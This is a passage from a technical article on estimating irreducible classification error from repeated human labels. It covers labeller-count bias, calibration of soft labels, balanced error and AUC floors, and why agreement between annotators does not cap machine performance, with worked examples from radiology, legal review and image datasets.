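An organisation has to approximate the posterior with the share of $m$ labellers who gave an answer. When $m$ is small, the estimated floor is too low on average. For example, if 40% of all competent readers would report a fracture on a film, its true contribution to the floor is 0.40, but the average estimate from three randomly chosen readers is 0.24.

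| Readers who say "fracture" | Probability | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.216 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.432 | 1/3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.288 | 1/3 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.064 | 0 |

With three readers, the expected minority share is 0.24. The share of readers who say "fracture" averages exactly 0.40, but the minority share counts whichever side is smaller. When two of the three readers say "fracture", it is 1/3 instead of 2/3, and when all three do, it is 0 instead of 1. The expected value is about 0.30 with five readers and about 0.395 with fifty. With a single reader it is always 0, because there is no second reader to disagree.

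Adding films does not remove the bias. With three readers per film, the fracture clinic's estimate settles at 5.7% however many films it includes, while the true floor is 8.2%. Two readers per film also give 5.7%, which is half the rate at which two readers disagree, and five give 6.7%. A clinic that can pay for 6,000 readings therefore gets a more accurate estimate from 300 films with 20 readers each than from 2,000 films with three readers each. The 20-reader estimate is about half a point too low on average, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The three-reader estimate has a standard error of only 0.3 points, but it is 2.5 points too low. Few hospitals can find 20 radiologists to read one film, so the bias is worst in tasks that need experts.

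The bias disappears if somebody reliable identifies the more likely answer for each case. The estimator then counts the labellers who gave the other answer, even if they are the majority, and one labeller per case is enough. But anyone who knows the more likely answer for every case already has the best possible classifier, and the method measures that classifier's error rate.

How large can the bias get? Ishida and colleagues proved that it is at most

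$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n\sqrt m)}{2m}}$$

This limit shrinks slowly as labellers are added, and it grows with the number of cases, which makes little sense for a bias that more cases leave unchanged. Ushio and colleagues proved a tighter one:

$$0\;\le\;R-\mathbb{E}[\hat R]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\min\!\left(\frac{L(c)}{m},\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right)\right],\qquad L(c)=\frac{c(1-c)}{|2c-1|}$$

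For the film with a posterior of 0.40, $L$ is 1.2, so with 50 readers the bias is at most 0.024, and the actual figure is about 0.005. For a film with a posterior of 0.99, the bias is at most 0.0002. Most of the bias therefore comes from close calls rather than near-unanimous cases.

The limit still depends on the unknown posteriors, so Ushio and colleagues derived a version that needs only a ceiling on the floor, such as the error rate of a good classifier. They illustrate it with the photographs of CIFAR-10, sorted into animals and objects. There are 10,000 test images with about 50 human labels each, and a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, has an error rate of 0.05%. The new limit on the bias is 0.00276, against 0.557 for the old one. The old figure is useless, because the floor of a task with two answers cannot exceed 0.5. (Ushio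 and colleagues restated the old formula without a factor of 2. The original version gives about 0.415, which is hardly more useful.)

The 0.00276 limit on the bias is too low because it combines an error rate on the original CIFAR-10 labels with repeated labels from CIFAR-10H, for which the floor is higher. For the same split into animals and objects, Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, estimated a floor of 0.50% from the CIFAR-10H labels. The ceiling must be at least that high, and entering 0.5% in the formula raises the limit on the bias to about 0.0095. That is still far tighter than the old limit, but the true floor could be almost three times the estimate. The actual bias is probably much smaller, since the formula assumes the least favourable spread of posteriors.

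### Tests on photographs

The mismatch between the two sets of CIFAR labels first showed up when Ishida and colleagues compared a Vision Transformer's error on the original labels with the floor estimated from CIFAR-10H. They split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, and each time the error was below the estimated floor, which should be impossible for any classifier. They first suspected that the model had in effect seen the test images, since some are near-copies of training images. When they removed the near-copies, and then when they used a newly collected test set, the error rose, especially on the new set, but stayed below the estimated floor. They concluded that the cause was the shrinking of the pictures, which had made the CIFAR-10H labellers less sure of what they saw.

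Ishida and colleagues then scored the models against answers drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H labellers, repeating the draw 20 times. The Vision Transformer's error now equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated floor, and they concluded that the model had reached the floor or was about to. But this test could not have produced an error clearly below the floor. If 80% of labellers call a picture an animal, any classifier will be wrong at least 20% of the time on that picture against a randomly drawn answer. The test does show that the model picks the majority answer on nearly every picture.

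Ishida and colleagues knew of only one large dataset with more than ten labels per case, CIFAR-10H, so they built a second from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site labelled its 10,000 test pictures for 6 or 8 cents per batch of ten, and the team threw out batches that took less than 30 seconds. The resulting dataset, Fashion-MNIST-H, has about 67 labels per picture. With the ten categories merged into two (shirts, dresses, coats and other tops against everything else), the estimated floor was 3.478%. A standard neural network, which the team had made no special effort to tune, had an error of 3.852% against randomly drawn labels. By this estimate, only about a tenth of the network's error was reducible.

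Jeong and colleagues extended the estimator to any number of answers by replacing the minority share with one minus the share of the most common answer. With repeated labels, the extended estimator has the same downward bias as the two-answer version. Their estimates show how much the floor depends on the number of categories.

| Number of categories | CIFAR-10H | Fashion-MNIST-H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 3.48% |
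| 3 | 1.77% | 9.32% |
| 10 | 4.56% | 28.25% |

Merging categories lowers the floor because a labeller who confuses a shirt with a pullover is still right about the merged group. With all ten categories, both estimates are about nine times the error rates of the best models, which were 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.09% on Fashion-MNIST. Jeong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap, that the models overfitted the test sets and that the labelling was careless or inexpert. Overfitting could hardly explain a ninefold gap. The 28% is better understood as the floor for predicting how a crowd worker will label a blurry grey picture, and it is a poor guide to how well a machine could recognise clothes. A law firm would have the same problem if it estimated its floor from the answers of hurried temporary reviewers.

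### Predicting which papers a conference accepts

A method that ignores the inputs is attractive when the inputs are hard to turn into numbers. Ishida and colleagues applied their method to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. For each paper, they averaged the reviewers' scores, giving more weight to reviewers who said they were confident. They then used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the actual decisions, to convert the average scores into probabilities of acceptance. To estimate the error floor, they took the smaller of each paper's probabilities of acceptance and rejection and averaged these values across papers.

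| Year | Estimated floor | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.8% | ±1.0 |
| 2018 | 8.7% | ±0.9 |
| 2019 | 7.9% | ±0.7 |
| 2020 | 8.8% | ±0.5 |
| 2021 | 9.3% | ±0.5 |
| 2022 | 9.6% | ±0.5 |
| 2023 | 8.0% | ±0.4 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewers set a probability of acceptance and that the area chair, the senior academic who decides, then accepts the paper at random with that probability. Ishida and colleagues think this is realistic because chairs usually follow very high or very low average scores, while borderline papers may be accepted or rejected.

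The method assumes that chance decides among papers with the same average score, which is doubtful. If the conference accepts half of the papers with a certain score, the method treats each decision as random and assigns those papers a 50% error rate. But the chair has also read the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion, and may have had a clear reason for each decision. A program that read the same material could probably predict many of them. The figures in the table are therefore floors for predicting decisions from average scores alone, and the floor for a program with the full file could be much lower.

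Other assumptions affect the estimate in different directions. The method treats each average score as exact, although different reviewers would have given a different one. The team also left out papers without a decision, such as those withdrawn by their authors or rejected by the organisers without review. Many of these were probably easy rejections, and leaving out easy cases raises the estimated floor. The S-shaped curve seems harmless by comparison. Ushio and colleagues later pooled 32,829 papers from 2017 to 2025 and used FeeBee, the test that adds artificial label noise, to compare ten ways of converting scores into probabilities. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, did best.

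The reference standard here is the chairs' decisions, and nobody measured separately which papers were good. The data therefore cannot support Ushio and colleagues' description of the floor for these decisions as the probability that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. A conference that rejected every good paper by a perfectly predictable rule would have an estimated floor of zero.

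### When the soft labels are distorted

Soft labels can be systematically wrong, as with the shrunken photographs. A doctor may report 70% confidence in diagnoses that are right 95% of the time, and a language model that labels documents may assign probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Ushio and colleagues call such values corrupted soft labels and propose correcting them with one hard label per case from the reference standard that matters, such as the original CIFAR label or the result of a later CT scan.

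Calibrating the scores, so that, for example, 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are fractures, is not enough to correct the estimate. At the hospital where half the patients have fractures, a program that gives every film a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated floor would be 50%, while the true floor is 16.5%. A calibrated score yields the floor for a classifier that sees only the score, and a constant score carries no information about the film.

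Ushio and colleagues therefore recommend isotonic calibration, which keeps the cases in order of their soft labels and replaces those labels with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the hard labels in squared error. Here is how it works on six invented films, sorted by the share of readers who reported a fracture.

| Share of readers | CT result | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | intact | 0 |
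| 0.20 | intact | 0 |
| 0.35 | fracture | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | intact | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | fracture | 1 |
| 0.90 | fracture | 1 |

The third and fourth films are in the wrong order, with a fracture below an intact bone, so the method gives both their average. The estimated floor falls from 24.2% with the readers' shares to 16.7% with the calibrated values. (Six films are far too few for a real estimate.)

The method works if the original soft labels put the cases in the right order, so that a film with a higher posterior always has a higher share. The shares themselves can be badly off. Under this assumption, Ushio and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of the estimate is at most

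$$C\left(n^{-1/3}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant that they do not specify. Halving the first term takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for exact soft labels. If each share comes from only $m$ labellers, chance variation can scramble the order, and the bound gains a term proportional to $1/(2\sqrt m)$. That is 0.07 with 50 labellers but 0.29 with three, so for three labellers the guarantee is practically empty.

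The order can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. An archive might hold equal numbers of two difficult kinds of film. On hairline cracks, 30% of readers report a fracture, but 90% of the bones are broken. On children's films, growing bone looks like a break, so 60% of readers report a fracture although only 20% of the bones are broken. The best classifier that can tell the two kinds apart is wrong 15% of the time. Isotonic calibration cannot give the cracks a higher value than the children's films, so it assigns 0.55 to both and estimates a floor of 45%. Such errors make the floor look too high, and an organisation that believed the estimate would stop improving its system too early.

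In experiments on simulated data and both image collections, uncorrected soft labels gave floor estimates that were far too high, and calibration brought them down to plausible values. When simulated labellers were too hesitant, adding more of them made the uncorrected estimate worse, because their average converged to the distorted value. The calibration method also mattered. On FeeBee, where 0 is a perfect score, isotonic calibration scored 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST and beta calibration scored 0.088. Platt scaling did about as well as isotonic calibration on most datasets, even though its usual justification does not apply to soft labels.

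All of this requires a hard label from outside the group whose judgments need correcting, and only tasks with some follow-up, such as a scan or an operation, have one.

### Balanced error and AUC for rare events

For tasks in which one answer is rare, Ushio and colleagues, in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the soft-label approach to balanced error and AUC. If $\theta$ is the share of positive cases, and $c$ and $c'$ are the posteriors of two cases drawn at random, the best achievable values are

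$$\text{BER}^*=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\min\!\left(\frac{c}{\theta},\frac{1-c}{1-\theta}\right)\right]$$

$$\text{AUC}^*=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{c(1-c'),\,c'(1-c)\}\big]}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

The estimators replace the averages with averages over the sampled cases. Suppose 2% of the documents in a lawsuit are responsive, and 96% of the documents have a posterior of 0.005 while the other 4% have a posterior of 0.38. The error floor is 2%, and a program reaches it by marking everything "not responsive". The lowest possible balanced error is 13.3%. To reach that, a program must flag the 4% with the higher posterior, which catches 76% of the responsive documents and wrongly flags 2.5% of the others. The highest possible AUC is 0.867.

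These measures are much more sensitive to small labelling errors. If reviewers accidentally pick the wrong answer on 1% of documents, whichever answer is right, the error floor rises from 2% to 3%, but the lowest balanced error rises from 13.3% to 25.4%. Most of the documents accidentally marked "responsive" come from the large easy group, and there are many of them relative to the truly responsive documents. The best program would still flag the same 4%. Ushio and colleagues list this stability as a reason to use the two measures with noisy labels, but only the choice of program is stable, not the size of the floor.

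Estimating the floor also takes more data when one answer is rare. With exact soft labels and a known $\theta$, the margin of error for the best AUC is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(\theta(1-\theta)n)}$. For 10,000 cases at 95% confidence, that is 3.8 points if half of the cases are positive and 13.7 points if 2% are. Matching the smaller margin with 2% positive would take almost 13 times as many cases. The margin for balanced error also widens when $\theta$ has to be estimated, and both margins widen further if the soft labels need calibrating. The method assumes that the same distortion applies to every case, so it doesn't cover the problem with cracks and children's bones.

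### Three labellers per text

Most real datasets have far fewer labellers per item than CIFAR-10H. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* uses GoEmotions, which has about 58,000 online comments with an average of 3.4 labellers each. The study introduces a procedure called BACE (Bias-corrected Affective Ceiling Estimation) to estimate the irreducible share of a classifier's error, which is the floor divided by the classifier's error rate. The main classifier disagrees with a randomly chosen labeller 38.8% of the time when the emotions are grouped into seven categories.

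The study compares three estimators. The first is the minority share, extended to questions with several possible answers. The second, an empirical Bayes method, estimates from the whole collection how often people agree and which emotions they confuse, then uses this to moderate the estimate from each comment's few labels. The third, NSB (after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek), was designed to estimate unpredictability from very small samples. The study measures each estimator's average error in a simulation with a known floor of 26.1%.

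| Estimator | Three labellers | Five labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share | −7.2 points | −4.4 points |
| Empirical Bayes | +0.1 points | +0.3 points |
| NSB | +6.4 points | +4.0 points |

The 95% confidence intervals of the minority share and NSB missed the true floor in all 100 simulated datasets, because these intervals account only for which texts were sampled. Empirical Bayes did very well in the simulations, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions it assumes, and real comments may not. On real comments, the estimated irreducible share is about 0.52 with the minority share and between 0.90 and 1.03 with NSB and empirical Bayes. Subtracting an estimate of careless answers from the minority share lowers the 0.52 to about 0.38.

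BACE also divides each comment's labellers into an estimating group, whose answers determine the floor, and a scoring group, whose answers determine the classifier's error. If the number of labellers is odd, the extra one joins the estimating group. Without the split, chance agreement among a few people would count twice. On the film where 40% of readers see a fracture, a program that copies the majority of three readers is wrong 24% of the time against those same three, but 47% of the time against a new reader. Scored against the original three, it would seem to beat the true floor of 40%.

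The split makes the groups tiny, with about 2.3 labels per comment in the estimating group, which worsens the downward bias. The split is also incomplete, because the classifier may have learned from the same labellers' answers during training.

A claim about the irreducible share counts as established only if it holds for the least favourable estimator, at the cautious end of its confidence interval, and whether the emotions are grouped into four or seven categories. One claim met these conditions, namely that at least about 33% of the main classifier's error is irreducible. That figure is based on 0.3375, the lowest result across several settings and random splits.

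The 33% figure is very cautious. With so few labels, the correction for careless answers removes too much. In a test modelled on GoEmotions, the correction estimated that 37.5% of answers were careless when 21.2% were, and it put the floor at 21.6% when the true floor was 37.3%. The classifier's error rate still includes disagreements with careless answers, which no program can predict. For labels this noisy, the uncorrected share of 52% is a better lower limit, though it is probably still too low. The 33% is closer to the share that would remain if labellers never answered carelessly.

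The irreducible share also depends on the classifier, because a weaker one has more reducible error. For GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024 that was wrong 52.6% of the time, the cautious estimate of this share was 0.285. When the study judged each emotion separately as present or absent, the original estimator of Ishida and colleagues and a simplified version of isotonic calibration both gave an average floor of 2.7%, compared with 3.7% for empirical Bayes and 11.2% for NSB. Isotonic calibration changed almost nothing because its soft and hard labels came from the same few people.

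The estimators have less room to differ when each item has more labellers. For comments with 3.4 labellers on average, the lowest and highest floors differ by 10 points with four categories and 13 points with seven. For the BRIGHTER collection, whose English texts have 8.5 labellers on average, the difference is about 5 points, though the different task may explain part of the decrease.

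## Why agreement between people is not the limit for a machine

Few organisations have enough labels per case to estimate a floor from soft labels. Many have only one figure, the rate at which two people gave the same answer on a sample, and they often treat it as a ceiling. If two lawyers agree on 68% of documents, the reasoning goes, no program can agree with a lawyer on more than 68%, so a program that reaches 68% is finished. The argument runs as follows:

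1. Two competent people who judge the same cases agree on some share of them, say 68%.
2. They disagree on the rest because some cases are hard and people are inconsistent, and more care would not remove all of the disagreement.
3. A program that learns from people's answers can at best become as good as another competent person.
4. So the program can agree with a person on at most 68% of cases.

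A program can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, because it need not be as erratic as a person. When two people judge the same cases, the slips of both lower their agreement. A program can give the more likely answer every time, so only the person's slips lower its agreement with that person. Erratic training labels do not prevent this, since random slips largely cancel out over many similar cases.

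### A counterexample and its reverse

Suppose two readers choose between two answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect program would agree with each reader on 80% of cases, because it agrees whenever the reader is right. It would agree with the majority of three such readers on 89.6% of cases, because all three are right on 51.2% and exactly two are right on 38.4%.

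The program does not have to be perfect. If it is right on 90% of cases and its mistakes are independent of the readers', it agrees with each of them on 74%.

A machine can also agree with readers more often than they agree with each other when no correct answer exists apart from what readers would say, because the most likely answer predicts a reader's answer at least as well as another reader's answer does. In the fracture clinic, two readers agree on 88.6% of films, and the best program agrees with a reader on 91.8%.

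Now suppose the two readers learned from the same senior colleague and make the same mistakes. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on every case. If programs are scored by agreement with these readers, one that copies them scores 100% while getting a fifth of the cases wrong, and a perfect one scores only 80% and looks worse than either reader.

| Cases that both readers get wrong | Agreement between the readers | Perfect program's agreement with either |
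|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 80% |
| 10% (half of each reader's mistakes shared) | 80% | 80% |
| 20% (all mistakes shared) | 100% | 80% |

With two possible answers, a perfect program beats the supposed ceiling only if the readers share fewer than half of their mistakes.

### Systems above the supposed ceiling

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim in language processing research that agreement between people limits machine performance. They quoted six papers that make the claim, some by leading researchers, but none cited a source. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one. The service did find six papers that reported 20 systems scoring above the agreement between annotators, on tasks such as picking out medical terms in clinical notes.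 The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

Some of these comparisons are uneven because researchers often set F1 beside kappa. Most of the papers scored systems by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of relevant items found. The two measures nearly match when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but not for yes-or-no questions. In a paper on detecting lies in court, kappa between annotators was between 0.01 and 0.20, but random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task gives an F1 of about 0.5 and a kappa of 0. Boguslav and Cohen also took the strong correlation between agreement and score among the 20 systems (0.807) as evidence that the effect was not noise. This evidence is weak because picking only systems that score above agreement, on a scale that stops at 1, tends to produce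 such a correlation.

Simulations avoid the problem of mismatched measures. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated two annotators who label cases described by a single number $x$. Each says "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, independently of the other. Each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels, and both annotators then labelled the same 100 test cases. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67 (kappa about 0.35), while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58 (kappa about 0.16). The model had learned to predict "yes" whenever $x$ was above zero, so only the annotator's labels were random when the two were compared.

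A second experiment made the setting more realistic. The annotators could have different thresholds, one lenient and one strict, and they could be more consistent. The model could lack a variable that the annotators used, or could answer with some randomness. Richie and colleagues ran 54 combinations 400 times each, and the model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of them. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In one fairly realistic combination, the model beat the agreement between annotators even though it lacked a minor variable and the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds.

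In seven of the eight combinations where the model lost, it answered with some randomness. In the eighth, the model was consistent but lacked an important variable, while the annotators were very consistent and shared a threshold. An organisation may well face the same situation if its reviewers know the background to a lawsuit and its program sees only the documents. The program can then be unable to match the level of agreement between the reviewers, but the remedy is to give it the background.

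Richie and colleagues suspect that the claim that human agreement limits machine performance persists partly because it makes systems look better than they are. Most older models also fell short of human agreement, and tasks with low agreement tend to have low scores. The belief has had drawbacks. SimLex-999, a collection of word-similarity judgments, was built partly because models had reached the "ceiling" on older collections, which might still have been useful.

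The claim that agreement between people limits a model's performance is still common. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes human annotations as a "clear upper bound on achievable performance". Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) made the same assumption in an earlier version of *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, then tested it and withdrew it. They studied which sentences people highlight in web documents, and measured overlap beyond what the position and length of the sentences would produce. The overlap between two readers was 0.036, and the overlap between one reader and the majority choice of the others was 0.050. The 95% interval for the second figure starts at 0.036, so the evidence for a gap is only suggestive. None of their 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. On this task, agreement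 between readers is a fair description of the ceiling for current models, but not a limit on what a model could do.

A model can also score above human agreement without having better judgment than the experts. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that beat the usual agreement between experts on a collection of brain recordings. The same team had labelled the whole collection, so a model could learn that team's habits, and the score did not reflect disagreement with other experts.

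### Accuracy without an answer key

Beating the agreement rate does not show that a system is more accurate than people, since accuracy is measured against a correct answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) examines what agreement figures alone can establish when a correct answer exists but nobody can observe it. The paper derives an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotator's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

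The limit on human accuracy assumes that annotators are positively correlated, so that one is at least as likely to be right when another is right. Two annotators then agree at least as often as both are right, which is at least the product of their accuracies. If $A$ is the average agreement over all pairs of annotators,

$$\text{average human accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{A}$$

For an agreement of 68%, the limit is 82.5%, and the true figure in the counterexample was 80%. (The strict theorem also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which loosens the limit when there are few annotators. The figures below leave those pairs out.)

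The limit on the model's accuracy is its ordinary benchmark score, meaning its agreement with the annotators' combined labels:

$$\text{model accuracy}\;\ge\;P(\text{model agrees with the combined label})$$

This holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. The model gets undeserved credit for matching wrong labels, but under this assumption it loses at least as much credit for correct answers that the labels contradict.

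Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, where the correct answer was the most common colour or the most common shape. Ten crowd workers labelled 100 pictures for each task. On colour, they were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. On shape, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. When the workers' majority was wrong, both image models were always right about colour, while on shape one was right 57.9% of the time and the other 89.5%. But these models had learned from computer-generated examples, not from the workers' answers, so they could not have picked up the workers' mistakes. Most models in practice do learn from human labels, so we can learn little about them from this check.

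They then applied the method to published results on two standard language tasks, judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Annotators per item | Upper limit for the average annotator | Best model's score | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 answers | 3 | 93.9% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
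| Sentiment, 5 answers | 3 | 66.0% | 59.1% | none |
| Sentence relations, 3 answers | 5 | 87.9% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

If the assumptions hold, the confidence is a lower bound on the probability that the model beats the average annotator. Only the result for sentence relations is strong.

When two people give different answers, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed $(1+A)/2$, where $A$ is the rate at which they agree, whatever the pattern of mistakes. This limit is 94.1% for two-way sentiment and 88.6% for sentence relations, and the best models score above both.

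The assumption about the model is much weaker. Suppose all readers hold the same wrong view on 10% of cases, and each also slips at random on 10% of all cases. Each reader is right 82% of the time, and two readers agree on 82% of cases. A program that learns the common view will match the majority of a large panel on almost every case. The method would estimate the program's accuracy at 100% and the readers' at no more than 90.6%, when the true figures are 90% and 82%. The program is better than the average reader in this example, but it still makes every mistake the readers have in common. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of true answers to test the assumptions, and they warn about annotators who collude.

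### What an agreement figure supports

The rate at which people agree limits how well a program can match them, but the limit is higher than the rate itself. Suppose again that there are two possible answers and two readers agree on 68% of cases.

- **Against the same two readers**, a program can match both where they agree but only one where they differ. Its average agreement with them is at most $(1+A)/2$, or 84%.
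- **Against a new reader** from the same large pool, the most that any program can reach is $(1+\sqrt{2A-1})/2$, or 80%. This is the Cover–Hart inequality from the nearest-neighbour method, rearranged.
- **The 68% itself** is the least that the best program could achieve against a new reader, provided that it sees everything the readers see.

For numerical ratings, the corresponding ceiling on a model's correlation with the mean rating is the square root of that mean's reliability, which rises with the number of ratings per item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) studied how safe streets look to people. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but with an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling was 0.737. The study's model reached 0.262, about 35% of that ceiling. The same result would look superhuman to anyone who mistook 0.138 for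 the ceiling.

A fair comparison also has to measure people and machines against the same standard. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which covers the quality of scientific figures, a system's scores were within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time, while pairs of raters were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. According to the benchmark's documentation, this should not be read as superhuman performance, because an average is easier to match than a single rater.

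Agreement can also help decide whether a model may replace one of several annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human label per item with the model's and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompting technique. Agreement rose in many of these passes, which could not happen if human agreement were a ceiling. A pass shows that the model preserves what the annotators have in common, including any mistakes they share.

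The assumption to look for when a report turns an agreement figure into "human-level" accuracy is usually called conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is known, one person's mistake gives no information about another's. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, uses this assumption to convert 71.7% agreement between annotators, with three possible answers, into a human accuracy of 83.9%. The study then checks how well the estimate predicts the rate at which all three annotators agree, and the match is close. But it would be equally close if all the annotators held the same wrong view on a tenth of the cases. The 83.9% would then be their agreement with the common view, and their accuracy would be lower.

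Medical statisticians have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them against. As Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tests often fail together because mild cases are hard for all of them, or because they work in the same way. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Assuming independence overstated the sensitivity of those two tests (the share of sick patients they detect) by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by almost 40 points in the worst cases. The standard statistical checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other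 two tests in at least half of the datasets.

Human readers can also make the same errors as each other, for example because they had the same training, follow the same guidelines or are misled by the same case. The agreement figures alone cannot rule this out, so a claim about human-level accuracy needs support from answers obtained some other way, such as from a later scan, for at least a sample of the cases.

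## Telling labelling mistakes from genuine ambiguity

Suppose a request in a lawsuit asks for all communications about a merger, and two law offices each have reviewers label 1,000 calendar entries for merger meetings. In both offices, 80% of reviewers label each entry "responsive" and 20% label it "not responsive". In the careless office, the instructions say that calendar entries count, so the right answer is always "responsive", but each reviewer mislabels 20% of the entries by mistake. In the divided office, the instructions don't mention calendar entries, and a fifth of the competent reviewers think a calendar entry is not a communication.

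Both offices have the same soft labels, so any method that works from vote shares gives each a floor of 20%. The careless office's floor disappears once the reviewers correct their slips, but the divided office's floor remains, however carefully everyone works, until someone rewrites the instructions. Hiring more reviewers would not help tell the offices apart, because a thousand of them would still split 80 to 20.

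| | Careless office | Divided office |
|---|---|---|
| Split on each entry | 80/20 | 80/20 |
| Two reviewers agree with each other | 68% | 68% |
| A reviewer asked again gives the same answer | 68% | 100% |
| Floor after everyone corrects their slips | 0% | 20% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A second round of labels would have solved it for the two clinics with matching archives, but telling mistakes from ambiguity here requires other kinds of evidence, such as who gave each answer, what the same person answers a month later, the reasons people give, or how the case turned out.

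### Models of labeller reliability

If an archive records who gave each answer, it can help separate mistakes from genuine ambiguity. Dissent that comes from the same people every time, rather than from everybody now and then, suggests a real division of opinion instead of carelessness. The oldest method that uses this pattern comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records in 1979, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their model assumes that each case has one true answer and that each labeller has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the labeller is to give each answer for each possible true answer.

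Nobody knows the true answers or the tables at the start, so the procedure estimates each from the other in turn:

1. Use the vote shares as provisional probabilities for each case.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate how common each answer is and how often each labeller gives each answer when a given answer is true.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probabilities for each case.
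4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let $\pi_k$ be the share of cases whose true answer is $k$, and $\phi_n(k,r_n)$ the probability that labeller $n$ gives the recorded answer $r_n$ when the truth is $k$. Then

$$P(\text{truth}=k)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_n \phi_n(k,r_n)$$

The method is attractive because it can overturn a majority. For example, consider a case where one reviewer is right 95% of the time, two others are each right only 60% of the time, and responsive and non-responsive documents are equally common. If the first reviewer marks a document "responsive" and the other two mark it "not responsive", the document has an 89% probability of being responsive.

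A lone dissenting vote is a problem when it comes from a different reading of the rules. Suppose five reviewers label ten documents. All five mark four emails about the merger "responsive" and four lunch invitations "not responsive". Four reviewers mark the remaining two documents, both calendar entries, "responsive", but the fifth, who reads "communications" narrowly, marks them "not responsive".

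The two entries start with a probability of 0.8. Step 2 then estimates that 56% of the documents are responsive, that the fifth reviewer misses 29% of those, and that the other four miss none but wrongly flag 9% of the non-responsive documents. Step 3 raises the probability for the two entries to 0.9998. In the next round, the fifth reviewer's estimated miss rate rises to 33% (two documents out of six) and stays there. The procedure now finds almost no uncertainty in the collection, although a reviewer chosen at random from the five would still disagree with the best program on 4% of documents.

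A model that assumes each document has one true answer can explain dissent only as error. It cannot distinguish the fifth reviewer's record from one produced by two careless clicks. In the divided office, it would rate the narrow readers as the least accurate reviewers.

The model also assumes that labellers behave the same way throughout and that their errors are conditionally independent, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. The first assumption fails when a reviewer gets tired, and the second fails when reviewers share the same training. If four reviewers learned the same wrong rule, the model would record the one reviewer who read the instructions properly as unreliable.

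The tables can also be large. By the formula in *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), the model would need 3,819 numbers for ten reviewers sorting documents into 20 categories, which is why that paper also tries a version in which all labellers share one table. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the basic model also doesn't allow for some cases being harder than others. Later models add a difficulty score, but according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether labels are enough to determine those models' parameters.

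The method works well when the assumption of one true answer is sound, as it is for tissue samples, which each come from a single organ. *BayesPath* (2026) applies it to an AI system that views a tissue slide several times and votes each time on which organ it came from. The votes alone were enough to identify the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle.
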